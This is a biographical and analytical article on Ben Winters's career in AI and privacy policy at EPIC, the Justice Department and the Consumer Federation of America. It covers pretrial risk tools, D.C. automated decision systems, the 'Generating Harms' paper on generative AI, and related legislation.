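# Ben Winters: career in AI and privacy policy, from EPIC to the Consumer Federation of America

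## Who is Ben Winters, and what posts has he held?

Ben Winters is an American lawyer who works on artificial intelligence and data privacy for public-interest groups. Since October 2024 he has directed AI and privacy work at the Consumer Federation of America (CFA), an association of nonprofit consumer organizations in Washington, D.C. Before that he spent more than four years at the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a privacy group in the same city, and some months at the US Department of Justice. Much of his work concerns automated decision-making systems, which is software that makes or helps make decisions about people, such as who gets housing or bail.

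At CFA, Winters leads advocacy on data privacy and automated systems and works with the federation's specialists in other subjects, according to his CFA staff page, *Ben Winters*. CFA has separate directors for insurance, housing, financial services, investor protection, food and product safety. In 2024, the year he arrived, the investor protection director published a report on AI in investment services, and colleagues pressed regulators about lenders' use of machine learning and insurers' tracking of customers' driving, according to CFA's *Annual Report 2024* (2025).

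The Consumer Federation of America (CFA) uses two versions of his title. In its annual report, chief executive Susan Weinstock's letter calls him "Director of AI and Privacy", while the staff list has "Director of AI and Data Privacy". Both versions also appear on the staff page, and CFA used the longer one when it published his reaction in *CFA Comment on White House National AI Policy Framework*. The job description is the same under both titles, so they almost certainly refer to one post.

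| Dates | Post | Organization |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 to at least January 2021 | Equal Justice Works Fellow | EPIC (host) |
| From some point after January 2021 to January 2023 | Counsel, leading the AI and Human Rights Project | EPIC |
| January 2023 to some point after January 26, 2024 | Senior Counsel, leading the same project | EPIC |
| Part of 2024, ending by October | Attorney Advisor, policy section of the Civil Rights Division | Department of Justice |
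| Since October 2024 | Director of AI and Privacy, also styled Director of AI and Data Privacy | CFA |

### The dates of the moves

Winters worked at the Civil Rights Division in 2024, between his jobs at EPIC and CFA. In *CFA State AI & Privacy Update # 1*, Winters (2025) introduced himself as CFA's director "as of October" and mentioned both EPIC and a "short stint" at the division. EPIC's *2024 Annual Report* (2025) includes a photograph of him speaking for EPIC at a Federal Trade Commission technology summit on January 25, 2024. An event notice, EPIC's *Practicing Law Institute*, listed him as senior counsel and head of the AI and Human Rights Project for a panel the next day on personal data in AI models. The government job therefore lasted at most about nine months, and may have been much shorter.

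EPIC's 2024 staff list still includes Winters as senior counsel, but it names Calli Schroeder as director of the AI and Human Rights Program. A list for a whole year can include people who left partway through, so it is weak evidence of when he left.

On January 16, 2023, EPIC (2023) announced that Winters and Schroeder had become senior counsel, and added that Winters had already led the AI and Human Rights Project as counsel. He was still a fellow in January 2021, when he testified before the Washington State legislature, according to EPIC's report that day. His two-year fellowship had begun in 2019, so he probably became counsel later in 2021.

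### Education and bar admissions

Winters has a bachelor of science degree in communication studies from the State University of New York at Oneonta and a law degree from the Benjamin N. Cardozo School of Law in New York City. At Cardozo he led the Data Law Society, a student group, and was the top editor of the school's *Journal of Equal Rights and Social Justice*. Most of his later work combines these two interests by examining how data systems treat people who already face discrimination. The fullest account of his training is in his speaker biography for CPDP, the Computers, Privacy and Data Protection conference in Brussels.

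As a law student, Winters interned at the New York attorney general's Bureau of Internet and Technology, which handles online consumer protection, and worked on telecommunications policy at Common Cause/NY, the state branch of a national good-government group. He is a member of the New York and District of Columbia bars.

His biographies from EPIC, CFA and CPDP omit the years of his degrees. Equal Justice Works, the nonprofit behind his fellowship, described its 2019 fellows as recent law school graduates, so he most likely finished at Cardozo in 2019 or shortly before.

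According to CFA, Winters is also an adjunct (part-time) professor at the University of the District of Columbia's David A. Clarke School of Law. CFA doesn't say what he teaches or when he started.

### The fellowship at EPIC

EPIC hosted Winters as an Equal Justice Works fellow, and the Philip M. Stern Fellowship paid for his place. Equal Justice Works helps new lawyers start careers in public-interest work. Each applicant designs a project with a host organization, and a sponsor, which may be a law firm, company, foundation or individual, pays for the fellow to spend two years on it. For the 2019 class, Equal Justice Works (2019) chose 76 fellows from 450 applications, with funding from 75 sponsors.

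His project was unusual for the program. The examples Equal Justice Works gave when it announced the class mostly involved direct help, such as protecting the rights of children with disabilities in Alabama, challenging vehicle impoundments that hurt foster youth in Los Angeles, and representing tenants in Chicago's eviction court. EPIC has no clients, so Winters had to address the technology that police and courts use by writing and testifying on policy and by doing the kind of research that went into EPIC's later reports on scoring systems. For example, he supported a Washington State bill that would have required public, regularly updated reports on the state's automated decision-making systems and prohibited AI profiling that produces significant legal effects for people.

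Winters set out his reasoning in an essay for the Equal Justice Works website, written sometime after February 2020. *Technology Adoption around the Criminal Justice System is a Tightrope* begins with the estimated 2.3 million people in American prisons, jails and detention facilities. Public anger about that number led some jurisdictions to adopt pretrial risk assessment tools, which score how likely a defendant is to miss court or be arrested again if released before trial. The stated aim was to lock up fewer people. Predictive policing software, face surveillance and gang databases were spreading over the same period.

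Winters accepts that simple tools in the legal system help people find the right form, understand a rule or get through an administrative hurdle. But he thinks most of the products that governments buy or adopt cause harm and carry biases that often go unrecognized and unregulated. His central point is that a system built on racially biased crime data will produce biased results, whatever its makers intended. A defendant could then be denied bail based more on zip code, income, education or social network than on the facts of the case.

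He adds some evidence that confidence in these tools was slipping. More than 100 civil rights organizations signed a statement against pretrial risk assessment in 2018, and two prominent supporters of the tools qualified their backing in February 2020. Two large predictive policing programs closed after oversight bodies published damning findings, and several cities banned facial recognition. Yet nearly every state still used some form of algorithmic risk assessment in criminal justice, and few had rules to protect people from it. He concludes that transparency and attention to how different kinds of disadvantage combine must come before a government adopts a tool. He also wants automated technology to meet a higher standard where liberty is at stake.

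The point about data is plausible. If police patrol one neighborhood much more heavily than another, its residents will be arrested more often for the same conduct, and a bail tool that counts past arrests will score them as riskier. But Winters states this as a general truth and does not measure it in any particular tool. How much of the bias reaches a given score depends on the records and on the factors the designers chose, so it has to be checked for each tool. He also doesn't compare the tools with judges, as defenders of the tools would want. A judge who sets bail without a score looks at much the same criminal record, so a biased tool might be better or worse than the judge.

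Outsiders cannot answer either question while a tool's inputs and results stay secret, which is probably the best argument for putting transparency first. Transparency is a milder demand than that of the 2018 signatories, who opposed pretrial tools outright. A government could disclose everything about a biased tool and still keep using it.

### EPIC and CFA

EPIC, founded in 1994, works to secure privacy as a fundamental right. It goes to court, files complaints with regulators, comments on proposed rules, testifies to legislatures, and obtains and publishes government records. It also writes model bills for state legislators to adopt or adapt, including one on data privacy released with Consumer Reports in September 2024. EPIC accepts no support from corporations or government agencies. Of its $3.04 million income in 2024, about $1.57 million came from grants and gifts, with the Ford Foundation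 and Craig Newmark Philanthropies among the funders, and $1.37 million came from court awards known as cy pres. EPIC's *cy pres* explains that these awards are money left in a class-action settlement fund after the class members have received their share, and that they go to groups whose work fits the subject of the case. EPIC's list of cases includes the litigation over Google's Street View, so some money from a technology company does reach EPIC, though through a court and not as a gift. Income from the awards varies widely. It was about $595,000 in 2023, less than half the amount in either 2022 or 2024.

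CFA, which dates from 1968, covers a much wider field, from salmonella in poultry to overdraft fees. Its members are organizations, including advocacy groups, credit unions and electric cooperatives, labor unions, public power utilities, and state and local consumer protection agencies. The Consumer Federation of America's *About CFA* gives the number of participating groups as "nearly 200", while its homepage gave "nearly 250" in December 2026. Members elect the board, which in 2024 included people from AARP, Consumer Reports, the United Auto Workers and Navy Federal Credit Union. They also pay dues, which for most organizations were between $75 and $1,000 a year according to SourceWatch's *Consumer Federation of America*, which draws on an older version of CFA's website. Dues on that scale would cover only a small part of the $3.6 million that CFA spent in 2024. CFA reported income of $9.3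 million that year but didn't break it down by source. Foundations provide some of the money; the Pew Charitable Trusts, for instance, funded a study of small mortgages. CFA is also more willing than EPIC to work with businesses. Its savings campaign for veterans has partnerships with Walmart, JPMorgan Chase and Capital One, though these belong to the campaign and not to Winters's side of the organization.

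The two groups spend similar sums and use many of the same methods, including comments to agencies, testimony and briefs in other people's lawsuits. CFA relies more on its network and the press. In 2024 it issued 84 press releases, and in one week that April it coordinated more than 150 advocates from 34 states. Its staff worked to schedule over 120 online meetings between these advocates and congressional offices. CFA's members also give it contacts in the states, where Winters said in his first newsletter that he expected a lot of new legislation on AI and personal data.

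## What did Winters's work at EPIC show about government scoring systems?

In his fellowship essay, Winters argued that biased crime data produce biased scores. To check whether this is true of a particular tool, a researcher has to know what goes into the score and how often the tool's predictions come true. In 2019 there wasn't even an official public list of which states used which tools, and Winters's first large project at EPIC was to compile a list.

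### Pretrial tools across the states

The project became EPIC's *Liberty at Risk* (2020). EPIC (2020) announced the first version on July 22 and updated it in September. EPIC published the report under its own name, but Legal Examiner's *Pretrial risk assessment tools under fire for bias*, a news article based partly on an interview with Winters, credits him as the report's creator.

Between September 2019 and July 2020, EPIC researched each state using public sources and documents it obtained through freedom of information requests. It recorded the tools in use in each state, where they applied, and whether anyone had done a validation study, which compares a tool's predictions with what the people it scored later did.

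The resulting table has entries for 49 states (North Dakota is missing), the District of Columbia and the federal government. Practice varied widely. Kentucky, New Jersey and Utah used a single tool statewide, while in California three counties used one tool and two used another. The table also includes tools for sentencing, parole and prisons, so it doesn't show that 49 states were scoring people for bail.

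EPIC listed insufficient validation among its main concerns, even though its own table has a "yes" for validation in 36 of the 49 states, because a "yes" could mean very little. Researchers had validated Idaho's questionnaire in 2002 and 2015, but not regularly or on local data. The studies EPIC cited included one from 2009 for Missouri and one from 2001 for Virginia. Mississippi law required validation every three years, but EPIC could find no published study. Local data matter because a score built on national records can be inaccurate for people in a county where the police arrest more readily or the courthouse is hard to reach.

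Readers also can't tell from a "yes" what the study found. In D.C., EPIC (2020) obtained a 2019 study that rated the pretrial tool's predictive ability "sufficient", along with a separate report on bias. The records also showed that the government had reviewed the tool and cut its factors from 70 to 43.

Even a good result would not resolve Winters's main worry. Some tools, including Alaska's, predict whether a defendant will be arrested again, which depends on the police as well as the defendant. High scores will therefore tend to look accurate in heavily patrolled neighborhoods. EPIC acknowledged that local validation can't remove all such problems from the data but still considered it essential.

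### A public tool and a secret one

Two of the tools that EPIC examined differ widely in design. The Public Safety Assessment (PSA), from the philanthropy Arnold Ventures, estimates the chance that a defendant will miss court, commit a new crime or commit a new violent crime. Its factors and scoring are public. It uses only historical facts, such as past convictions, so it requires no interview. COMPAS, from the company Equivant (formerly Northpointe), estimates the risks of flight and reoffending. An interviewer fills in a questionnaire of more than 100 questions, and the company treats the method as proprietary. Outsiders could study one version of the questionnaire only because the news organization ProPublica had uncovered it in 2016.

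Some of Winters's criticisms apply to only one of these designs. He told Legal Examiner that some tools count the "criminality of your family or social network", and that the result in effect criminalizes people for their age, race or poverty. Idaho's questionnaire fits that description because it has items on criminal friends, high-crime neighborhoods and reliance on social assistance. The PSA does not fit it, since age is its only demographic factor, according to Alison Shames, co-director of Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research, which Arnold Ventures funds. A critic of the PSA has to argue from the criminal record itself, which is harder because judges have always considered it.

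Secrecy matters most when a court uses a score, as in the case of Eric Loomis. A Wisconsin court relied partly on a COMPAS score in sentencing him to six years in prison and five years of extended supervision. Loomis argued that this violated due process, the constitutional guarantee of fair procedure. He had a right to a sentence based on accurate information and his own circumstances, but he couldn't check whether the score met either requirement because its workings were a trade secret. The Wisconsin Supreme Court conceded that COMPAS predicts from data about groups, and it urged judges to be cautious. But it upheld the sentence because the score was not the only basis for it.

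This test is easy for a court to meet. A judge almost always has some basis for the sentence besides the score, so a defendant will rarely win. The defendant also has no way to learn whether the score contained a mistake or how much it added to the sentence.

Idaho addressed part of the problem in March 2019 with a law that makes public the records used to build and validate pretrial tools, lets defendants review the calculations behind their scores, and bars developers from withholding this material as a trade secret. EPIC wanted similar laws nationwide, with agencies publishing more of the information without being asked. But a law about pretrial tools would not have helped Loomis, whose score was used in sentencing.

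Another lawsuit, *Rodgers v. Christie*, concerned the opposite kind of error. A woman whose son was murdered blamed the PSA for the killer's pretrial release and sued under New Jersey's product liability law. A federal appeals court upheld the dismissal, holding that the PSA is not a product because it is neither distributed commercially nor tangible.

### Regulation or abolition

Arnold Ventures and Shames defended the tools by comparing them with money bail, under which a dangerous defendant with money can go home while a harmless one without it stays in jail. They considered this a much greater injustice than any caused by the scores. They also argued that research-based scores improve on a judge's instinct, which Shames said can depend on a defendant's skin color, address or attitude in court.

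The comparison with money bail is fair, but it doesn't show that the score itself helps. Shames said that pretrial release often rises when a jurisdiction adopts the PSA "along with other improvements". If a county restricts cash bail and introduces a score in the same year, the bail restriction may account for the whole rise in releases. The other evidence at the time was poor. Only nine jurisdictions interviewed for *Mapping Pretrial Injustice*, a survey published in 2020, reported that their pretrial jail populations had fallen after they adopted a tool, and most jurisdictions didn't track the effect. EPIC wrote that there was no evidence that the tools were better than the alternatives. That lack of evidence is unsurprising given the lack of tracking, and it leaves the defenders' claim more unproven than refuted.

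Winters told Legal Examiner that "we do not condone" the use of the tools, but that governments that do use them should regulate them "pretty heavily". For courts asking what should replace the scores, he proposed legislation that presumes release.

EPIC recommended that governments publish each tool's developer, purpose, data, logic and decision rules. It also recommended that they fit the tool to local data and history and limit the personal information it collects and shares. Its strictest recommendation was for regular independent studies of accuracy and bias. If a study found that a tool worked poorly or worsened disparities, the government would need new authorization to keep using it. This rule could end a tool's use without a ban if someone pays for the studies and acts on them.

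### Twenty-nine systems in one city

EPIC's next large investigation covered a single city but went well beyond the courts. EPIC released *Screened & Scored in the District of Columbia* on November 1, 2022, after 14 months of work. The report contains four case studies, a table of 29 automated tools, and two vignettes meant to show what being scored feels like. The researchers combined legal research and interviews with more than 20 freedom of information requests, according to Digital Government Hub.

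Winters's part in this report is harder to establish. Digital Government Hub, an online library of public-sector research, lists Enid Zhou and Virginia Eubanks among the authors. Winters led EPIC's AI and Human Rights Project during the research, described the coming report to the D.C. Council, and spoke about its subject on an EPIC panel that September. He also wrote a companion piece on legal definitions. He clearly helped shape and promote the work, but the findings are best treated as EPIC's.

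Getting the records was slow. "The results we're getting are straight-up non-responses or truly pulling teeth," Winters said in The Markup's *Why It's So Hard to Regulate Algorithms* (2022). Four D.C. agencies, including the public schools and the child welfare agency, had still not answered when EPIC posted its documents online at *Screened & Scored in D.C.* The count of 29 systems is therefore probably too low.

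Caseworkers for homeless people use one of the tools, the Vulnerability Index and Service Prioritization Decision Assistance Tool (VI-SPDAT), to rank applicants for housing by need, since there isn't enough for everyone. Too low a score can keep an applicant from getting permanent supportive housing. The District also has a longer version for people who seem highly vulnerable but score too low on the first, so officials evidently knew the short version missed some of the people it was meant to find. Washington Lawyer's *Algorithmic Accountability* (2024) reported that EPIC's investigation had found unintended racial disparities in the results. Without the score, caseworkers would still have to rank people some other way, which would be even harder for an outsider to audit.

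The second tool looks for fraud. The D.C. Department of Human Services used FraudCaster, from the Thomson Reuters subsidiary Pondera, to score people receiving food stamps, and the employment department used it for unemployment insurance. EPIC pieced together how it works from contracts and design documents in several states:

1. The software combines agency files with information from credit reporting agencies, location services, social media and data brokers, which are companies that collect and sell personal data.
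2. It looks for warning signs and turns them into a risk score. For food stamps, the signs include a dead or imprisoned recipient, shopping trips of 25 miles or more, "excessive" changes of address, and two households on one internet address.
3. Investigators see the highest-risk cases first, along with recommendations.
4. The outcomes of their investigations go back into the software to adjust later scores.

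A payment to a dead person deserves a look, but the other signs often have innocent explanations, several of which are common among poor people. A family may live far from a cheap supermarket, move often because it can't keep up with the rent, or share a neighbor's internet connection. The final step could make such mistakes last. If agencies mainly investigate the people the software flags, they learn little about fraud among everyone else, and the software keeps flagging the same kinds of people.

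Pondera says the score only helps agencies decide where to spend their effort. If so, the harm depends on what investigators do next and how many flagged people are innocent. Pondera published no error rates, though its chief executive said publicly that he believed 75% of applications to federal programs in some states were "very likely fraud".

EPIC's main legal argument was again about due process. WTOP's *Report on 'automated decision making' in DC raises questions about accuracy, fairness* (2022) summarized the point that a judge's decision leaves a paper trail and can be appealed. A person who loses benefits after a secret score, by contrast, may not know what to challenge. EPIC recommended that agencies explain how their systems work and stop relying entirely on the results, according to MeriTalk, a government technology news site.

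### Deciding what the law should cover

The count of 29 depends on what qualifies as an automated decision-making system. EPIC's table includes the fraud and housing scores, and also a police gang database, license plate readers and a set of interactive charts for planning schools. Some readers would count only a few of these as automated decision-making.

Winters (2022), in *What's in a name*, defended a broad definition of AI, because a law limited to advanced techniques would leave out simple tools that can do as much damage. A bail score may just be points for past convictions, added up on a form. EPIC had acknowledged in *Liberty at Risk* that pretrial tools are often not AI in the traditional sense. If a law covered only machine learning, it wouldn't apply to an agency's scoresheet, and vendors would have a reason to describe their products as ordinary software.

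Winters compared definitions from scholars, two American bills and the European Union's draft AI Act. The Washington State bill, SB 5116, came closest to what he wanted. It covered any software that automates, aids or replaces a decision affecting a resident's welfare or rights, and excluded tools such as spam filters, calculators and databases when they play no such role. Coverage depended on how a tool was used, regardless of its complexity. Winters recommended a broad general definition of this kind, with narrower categories inside it for technologies that need special treatment, such as a ban.

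Winters accepted the main drawback, that organizations with simple tools would have to comply too. But he didn't address a possible loophole in the D.C. bill he quoted. It covered decisions that use "machine learning, artificial intelligence, or similar techniques", and a company with a plain scoresheet could argue that it used none of these. Three weeks earlier, EPIC had praised the same bill's "expansive definition of an algorithm" in testimony that Winters signed. Whether the definition was that broad would have depended on how courts read "similar techniques". After leaving EPIC, Winters returned to the subject with EPIC's Kara Williams in *Specific Terms for Specific Risks* (2025), which criticized the habit of calling everything "AI".

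### Washington State's SB 5116

Winters testified on January 20, 2021, for SB 5116, a bill that applied to public agencies. He endorsed its reporting duty and limits on profiling. The bill would also have barred agencies from AI-enabled profiling in public spaces. Before using a system, an agency would also have had to publish a report showing that it was not discriminatory, according to GeekWire, a Seattle technology news site. The ACLU of Washington supported the bill.

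The Association of Washington Cities (2022) objected to the bill's demands on staff time, its unfunded reporting requirements, rules written by a state agency without local input, and new exposure to lawsuits. These are real burdens for a small town. But in the same notice, the association asked its members whether they were using any such system, and it was still asking a year later, when a successor bill came up. It evidently had no list either, which supports EPIC's case for requiring one.

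A Senate committee approved a revised version in February 2021 and sent it to the budget committee, Ways and Means, as the Washington State Legislature's *Senate Bill Report SB 5116* (2021) records. Ways and Means scheduled a session on the bill for February 7, 2022 but took no action, according to LegiScan's *Bill Text* (2021), and it died.

The Nexus of Privacy's *Another try at regulating Automated Decision Systems in Washington state* credits the bill with a small provision in the state budget, enacted in May 2021, which set up a working group to recommend changes in the law on how public agencies develop, buy and use automated decision systems. *Liberty at Risk* had described such groups as largely ineffective because they often couldn't get the information they needed. The bill's sponsor, Bob Hasegawa, tried again in 2023 with SB 5356. The Association of Washington Cities' *Wait, what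 does this bill do* (2023) noted that similar bills had by then come up for several years without reaching the other chamber.

### The D.C. algorithms bill

The Stop Discrimination by Algorithms Act came from the office of the District's attorney general, Karl Racine. *AG Racine Testimony on Bill 24-558* describes three sets of duties. Companies would be barred from using algorithms to discriminate in education, jobs, housing, or services such as health care and insurance. They would have to audit their systems for bias every year and report to the attorney general. They would also have to tell people when they used an algorithm, explain unfavorable decisions, and let people correct wrong data. Most businesses with annual revenue below $15 million would be exempt unless they handled a lot of data on residents.

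Winters and his colleague Sara Geoghegan spoke for EPIC at the hearing on September 22, 2022 (EPIC, 2022), and signed its written statement of October 6. In that statement, EPIC (2022) gave most weight to enforcement. The bill had a private right of action, so an injured person could sue without waiting for the attorney general. It also let people win by showing a discriminatory effect, without proving intent. EPIC argued that proof of intent is nearly impossible to find when the evidence is protected as a trade secret.

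EPIC also asked for the bill to rely on independent auditors with enough access to do the job, instead of on companies' internal audits. It cited HireVue, which sold software for scoring job applicants. According to EPIC, the company had claimed that an audit found its product free of bias, which significantly overstated what the audit showed.

The bill only loosely matched EPIC's D.C. research. Racine described its duties as falling on companies, so it would have applied more clearly to contractors such as Pondera than to the agencies that hired them. The D.C. Policy Center, a local research group, supported the bill's aim but objected that it covered too many businesses and was too vague about how to identify discrimination in an algorithm. The second objection has some merit, because a company can't audit for bias until it knows which measure of bias to use, and different measures can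 produce different results for the same tool.

The committee never voted on the bill. Its chair, Robert White, wrote in *Councilmember Robert White Shares Path Forward for Stop Discrimination by Algorithms Act* that too little time was left in the session to bar harmful discrimination without disrupting useful algorithms across the economy. He promised to advance the bill in the first quarter of 2023. Councilmembers reintroduced it on February 2, 2023, but it never left committee and expired when the session ended on December 31, 2024, according to BillTrack50's *Stop Discrimination by Algorithms Act of 2023* (2023).

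## What did Winters work on in 2023 and 2024, at EPIC and the Justice Department?

In November 2022, OpenAI released ChatGPT and EPIC published its study of automated tools in the District of Columbia. Within six months, Winters and his colleagues had written a long paper on generative AI, which produces text, images, audio or video on request. In 2024 he took a federal job, where he again worked on discrimination by automated systems.

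### *Generating Harms*

EPIC released the paper on May 23, 2023 (EPIC, 2023). Eight people contributed to it, and Winters was one of its four editors. The chapters have no bylines, so the introduction, which he signed, is the only part that is certainly his writing.

*Generating Harms: Generative AI's Impact & Paths Forward* (Fergusson, Fitzgerald et al., 2023) sorts harms by subject and by type of injury. Each main chapter takes a subject, such as copyright or labor, and lists the physical, economic, reputational, psychological and other injuries people could suffer. The types come from two existing lists, one of privacy harms by the law professors Danielle Citron and Daniel Solove and one of algorithmic harms by the computer scientist Joy Buolamwini. Identity theft, for example, falls under data security. It is an economic harm if a lender turns the victim down, and a physical one if the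 police arrest the victim for the thief's crimes.

Winters told Hendrix (2023), in the interview *Responsible Release and Accountability for Generative AI Systems*, that he wanted to give people concrete language for the problem, so that policy responses would not be "vague things that are directed by corporations". The scheme helps with that, since a court or legislator usually needs to know what kind of injury is at stake. But it doesn't show how common or serious each harm is. Almost every subject has a long list of injuries, and a legislator with time for one bill couldn't tell from the lists which to tackle first.

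Two of the paper's main subjects are election deception and deepfakes. It covers these others as well:

| Subject | An example in the paper | A proposed remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Data collection | Photos from private medical records turned up in LAION-5B, a database for training image generators | Limits on the use of personal data for training |
| Data security | Samsung employees put confidential information into ChatGPT | Staff training and repairs to known weaknesses |
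| Intellectual property | Three artists sued companies that make image generators | Compulsory licenses for protected works in training data |
| Labor | A contractor for OpenAI paid Kenyan workers less than $2 an hour to label toxic text | A share of the profits for the workers involved |
| Climate | Training GPT-3 used an estimated 185,000 gallons of water | Public reports on energy and resource use |
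| Market power | Microsoft invested more than $10 billion in OpenAI | More resources for antitrust enforcers |

Discrimination has a one-page section instead of a full chapter because the authors thought it was part of every other risk. They wrote that generative AI is unsuitable for decisions about important life opportunities, which extends EPIC's earlier worries about scoring systems to chatbots. *Rodgers v. Christie*, the lawsuit over a pretrial tool, comes up again because the court's narrow view of what counts as a product could block product liability claims against AI companies.

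### Election deception and deepfakes

Winters told Hendrix that he was most concerned about misinformation, disinformation and scams. Lies about voting were common before ChatGPT. In 2022, voters in at least five states received texts with deliberately false voting information. Generative AI makes such lies cheaper to spread. A language model can write many different human-sounding messages, a voice generator can read them aloud, and an automatic dialer can deliver them. Data brokers can supply phone numbers and information about people's religion or mental health, which helps a liar choose targets.

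EPIC proposed a law against intimidating or deliberately misinforming people about an election or a candidate, by any means. The Deceptive Practices and Voter Intimidation Prevention Act, a bill that predated the generative AI boom, would have done this. Winters called it his first priority and wanted it to include a private right of action. His examples of such misinformation were a message telling people to vote on the wrong day and a fake recording of LeBron James endorsing Donald Trump.

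A court could check both of those claims fairly easily. But EPIC's wording was broader, and a ban on deceiving people about a candidate could reach a lot of ordinary campaigning. That would raise problems under the First Amendment, which protects some false speech. Winters called aspects of generative AI "genuinely difficult to regulate" in an article quoted in EPIC's *Slate: A.I.'s Groundhog Day* (2023).

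The kind of attack he feared came within a year. Days before New Hampshire's presidential primary in January 2024, robocalls imitating President Biden's voice urged Democrats to save their votes for November, according to the paper's sequel, *Generating Harms II* (Fergusson, Geoghegan and colleagues, 2024). The Federal Communications Commission, an existing agency, then outlawed robocalls with AI-generated voices before Congress acted.

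The chapter on harassment is mainly about deepfakes, which are realistic fake images or videos of real people. People who made early deepfakes had to build a machine-learning model and train it on pictures or recordings, but newer services needed only a few images or a written description. The paper's case study is Rana Ayyub, an Indian investigative journalist. In April 2018 a pornographic video with her likeness spread online. Her home address and phone details leaked too, and she received death and rape threats.

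Many American laws would not help someone in her position. Laws on nonconsensual pornography often apply only if the maker intended harm, and a person who makes a deepfake for private enjoyment may not intend any. Some privacy claims require that private facts were exposed, but a deepfake uses public photos to show a scene that never happened. The victim often can't find out who made the deepfake.

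EPIC proposed weakening the intent requirement and extending privacy or copyright claims to fictional depictions made with reckless disregard for the victim. Neither change helps when the maker is unknown, so EPIC also considered lawsuits against the companies involved. Section 230, a federal law, protects internet companies from liability as publishers of other people's content. EPIC argued that the law should not protect a company whose tool turns a harmless photo into a harmful image, because the tool contributes materially to the harm. This is a good argument against a company that runs an image service, but it is less useful when people run the software on their own computers. In January 2025, Winters still considered the laws on nonconsensual images, video and audio insufficient.

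### What Winters argued

In his introduction, Winters wrote that generative AI, though new, caused old problems, which companies had made worse by rushing products to market. He took this as clear evidence that self-regulation had failed. He worried that lawmakers would support AI development and ask for only marginal disclosures in return. He wanted them to prohibit high-risk uses, address how easily disinformation spreads, require disclosures that let people give informed consent, and strengthen consumer protection agencies.

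The prohibitions matter because disclosure doesn't always help. A tenant who learns that a landlord uses AI to screen applicants may have nowhere else to apply. But Winters did not define high-risk uses, and defining them is probably the hardest part of writing such a law. The paper's recommendation to limit generative AI to "low-risk settings" doesn't make the distinction clear either. For example, doctors were already using the tools to summarize patient visits, and it isn't obvious whether that would count as low-risk.

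Winters contrasted present harms with "existential" risks, which he called speculative and compared to *I, Robot*. He told Hendrix that the focus on abstract future harms was the "whole genesis" of the paper. He thought talk of distant dangers, new agencies and licensing schemes, including by OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman, drew attention away from solutions already available.

The distinction between present and future risks was less clear than this suggests. His introduction lists robots replacing workers among the speculative risks, but the labor chapter treats job loss as a serious near-term concern. The chapter on information manipulation also makes a prediction, warning that hackers could soon use chatbots to create malware.

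Winters told Hendrix that companies had an incentive to "hoard and collect as much data as possible" because they might later use or sell it. There were no real federal controls on collecting data for one purpose and using it for another. His second priority was therefore data minimization, a rule that a company may collect and use only the personal data it needs to provide the service a person asked for. In 2023 he also spoke at an IAPP event for privacy professionals about "model disgorgement", a penalty that forces a company to delete a model it built unlawfully.

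Data minimization would have been a much bigger change than a disclosure rule. The 2023 paper acknowledged that data minimization principles were "fundamentally at odds" with building large training sets from public information without disclosure or consent. It said developers could build the same tools with less data but gave no example. The sequel quotes the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency, as explaining that performance improves with the size of the model and the size and quality of the dataset. Privacy may be worth some loss of performance, but the 2023 paper did not weigh that loss.

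His third priority was for developers to publish the environmental footprint of their models. He was fairly hopeful about the politics of privacy. By his count, the number of state privacy bills had grown from two in 2018 to about 60 in 2022.

### The predictions and the sequel

The paper describes generative AI as of May 15, 2023. Later evidence supports some of its warnings better than others. There is good evidence that people have used AI to try to deceive voters, but much less that this has changed the result of an election. In Slovakia, fake audio of a party leader discussing how to rig an election appeared days before the vote. His party lost, but the recording may not have been the reason.

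The warning about malware had some basis in 2023, since security professionals had already noticed hackers discussing how to use ChatGPT in attacks. But the authors wrote that chatbots could not yet develop novel malware from scratch.

Copyright law is still partly unsettled, as it was in 2023. Two California judges ruled for AI companies on fair use in June 2025, though one said such copying would often be illegal, according to *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training* (The Rio Times, November 2026). Anthropic settled separate claims over pirated books for $1.5 billion.

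The authors thought it was too early to tell whether AI would devalue or replace workers, and cited studies with conflicting findings.

According to EPIC's *Generative AI Potential Benefits are Overshadowed by Actual Harms* (2024), EPIC published the sequel on May 15, 2024, with four new subjects: elections, privacy, declining data quality and content licensing. Winters is not among the sequel's contributors or editors, and his colleague Calli Schroeder signed the introduction. Since he had helped edit the first paper, his absence suggests he left EPIC well before May 2024, though he may have been busy with other work.

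### The Civil Rights Division

Winters focused on algorithmic harm at the Justice Department's Civil Rights Division, which enforces federal laws against discrimination, according to the Consumer Federation of America (CFA). He wrote in his first CFA newsletter that he had helped with work related to President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI, and had helped the division address newer ways people use data and automated systems to violate civil rights.

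EPIC had pushed for some of this work. A week before the order, it urged Biden to invest in staff and resources to oversee the government's own use of AI, according to Bloomberg Law's *AI Executive Order Should Boost Oversight, Privacy Group Urges* (2023). EPIC's executive director, Alan Butler, praised the order in EPIC's *White House Publishes Wide-Ranging AI Executive Order* (2023). Winters moved from EPIC to an office that had to carry out the order.

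The text in the Federal Register (2023) required the attorney general to help agencies enforce existing civil rights laws where AI was involved. The head of the Civil Rights Division had 90 days to convene the heads of federal civil rights offices to discuss how to prevent algorithmic discrimination, coordinate better, involve the public and develop training or guidance. The attorney general also had to consider offering guidance and training to state, local, tribal and territorial investigators and prosecutors.

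Another task was close to Winters's early work at EPIC. The attorney general had a year to report to the president on AI in criminal justice, including bail, sentencing, parole, predictive policing and risk assessments, and had to recommend safeguards and limits on its use. Neither Winters nor CFA mentions him having a role in the report, which was due in late October 2024, the month he started at CFA.

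These tasks relied on existing laws, so much depended on how actively the division used them. The technology policy group Upturn and nine other organizations wanted more than meetings. In their *Letter to DOJ re: AI Executive Order* (2024), they asked for a joint policy statement on algorithmic discrimination and a working group to improve the government's own testing. They also wanted agencies to pursue ways to make companies regularly test their systems and look for less discriminatory alternatives.

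The division held its fourth meeting of civil rights officials on October 9, 2024. They discussed audits for algorithmic bias but announced no specific enforcement actions or policies, according to Mintz's *Led by DOJ, Federal Agencies Convene to Coordinate Safeguarding Civil Rights from AI-Related Harms*. The Justice Department reported that the division had recently hired a chief technologist, Laura Edelson, to expand its capacity for AI enforcement. The department's account doesn't mention Winters, who may already have left, so his contribution to the division's work is known only from his brief description.

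President Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, as Counsel Stack notes in its copy of the US Code. Another order that month required officials to review all actions taken under the revoked order (Federal Register, 2025).

An order in April may have mattered more for algorithmic discrimination. It directed agencies to give low priority to enforcing disparate-impact liability, according to the Federal Register (2025). Under that kind of liability, a practice can be illegal for disproportionately harming a protected group, even unintentionally. EPIC had supported it in the D.C. algorithms bill. The order did not repeal the underlying statutes, so workers could still sue under federal employment law, but they could expect less help from the government.

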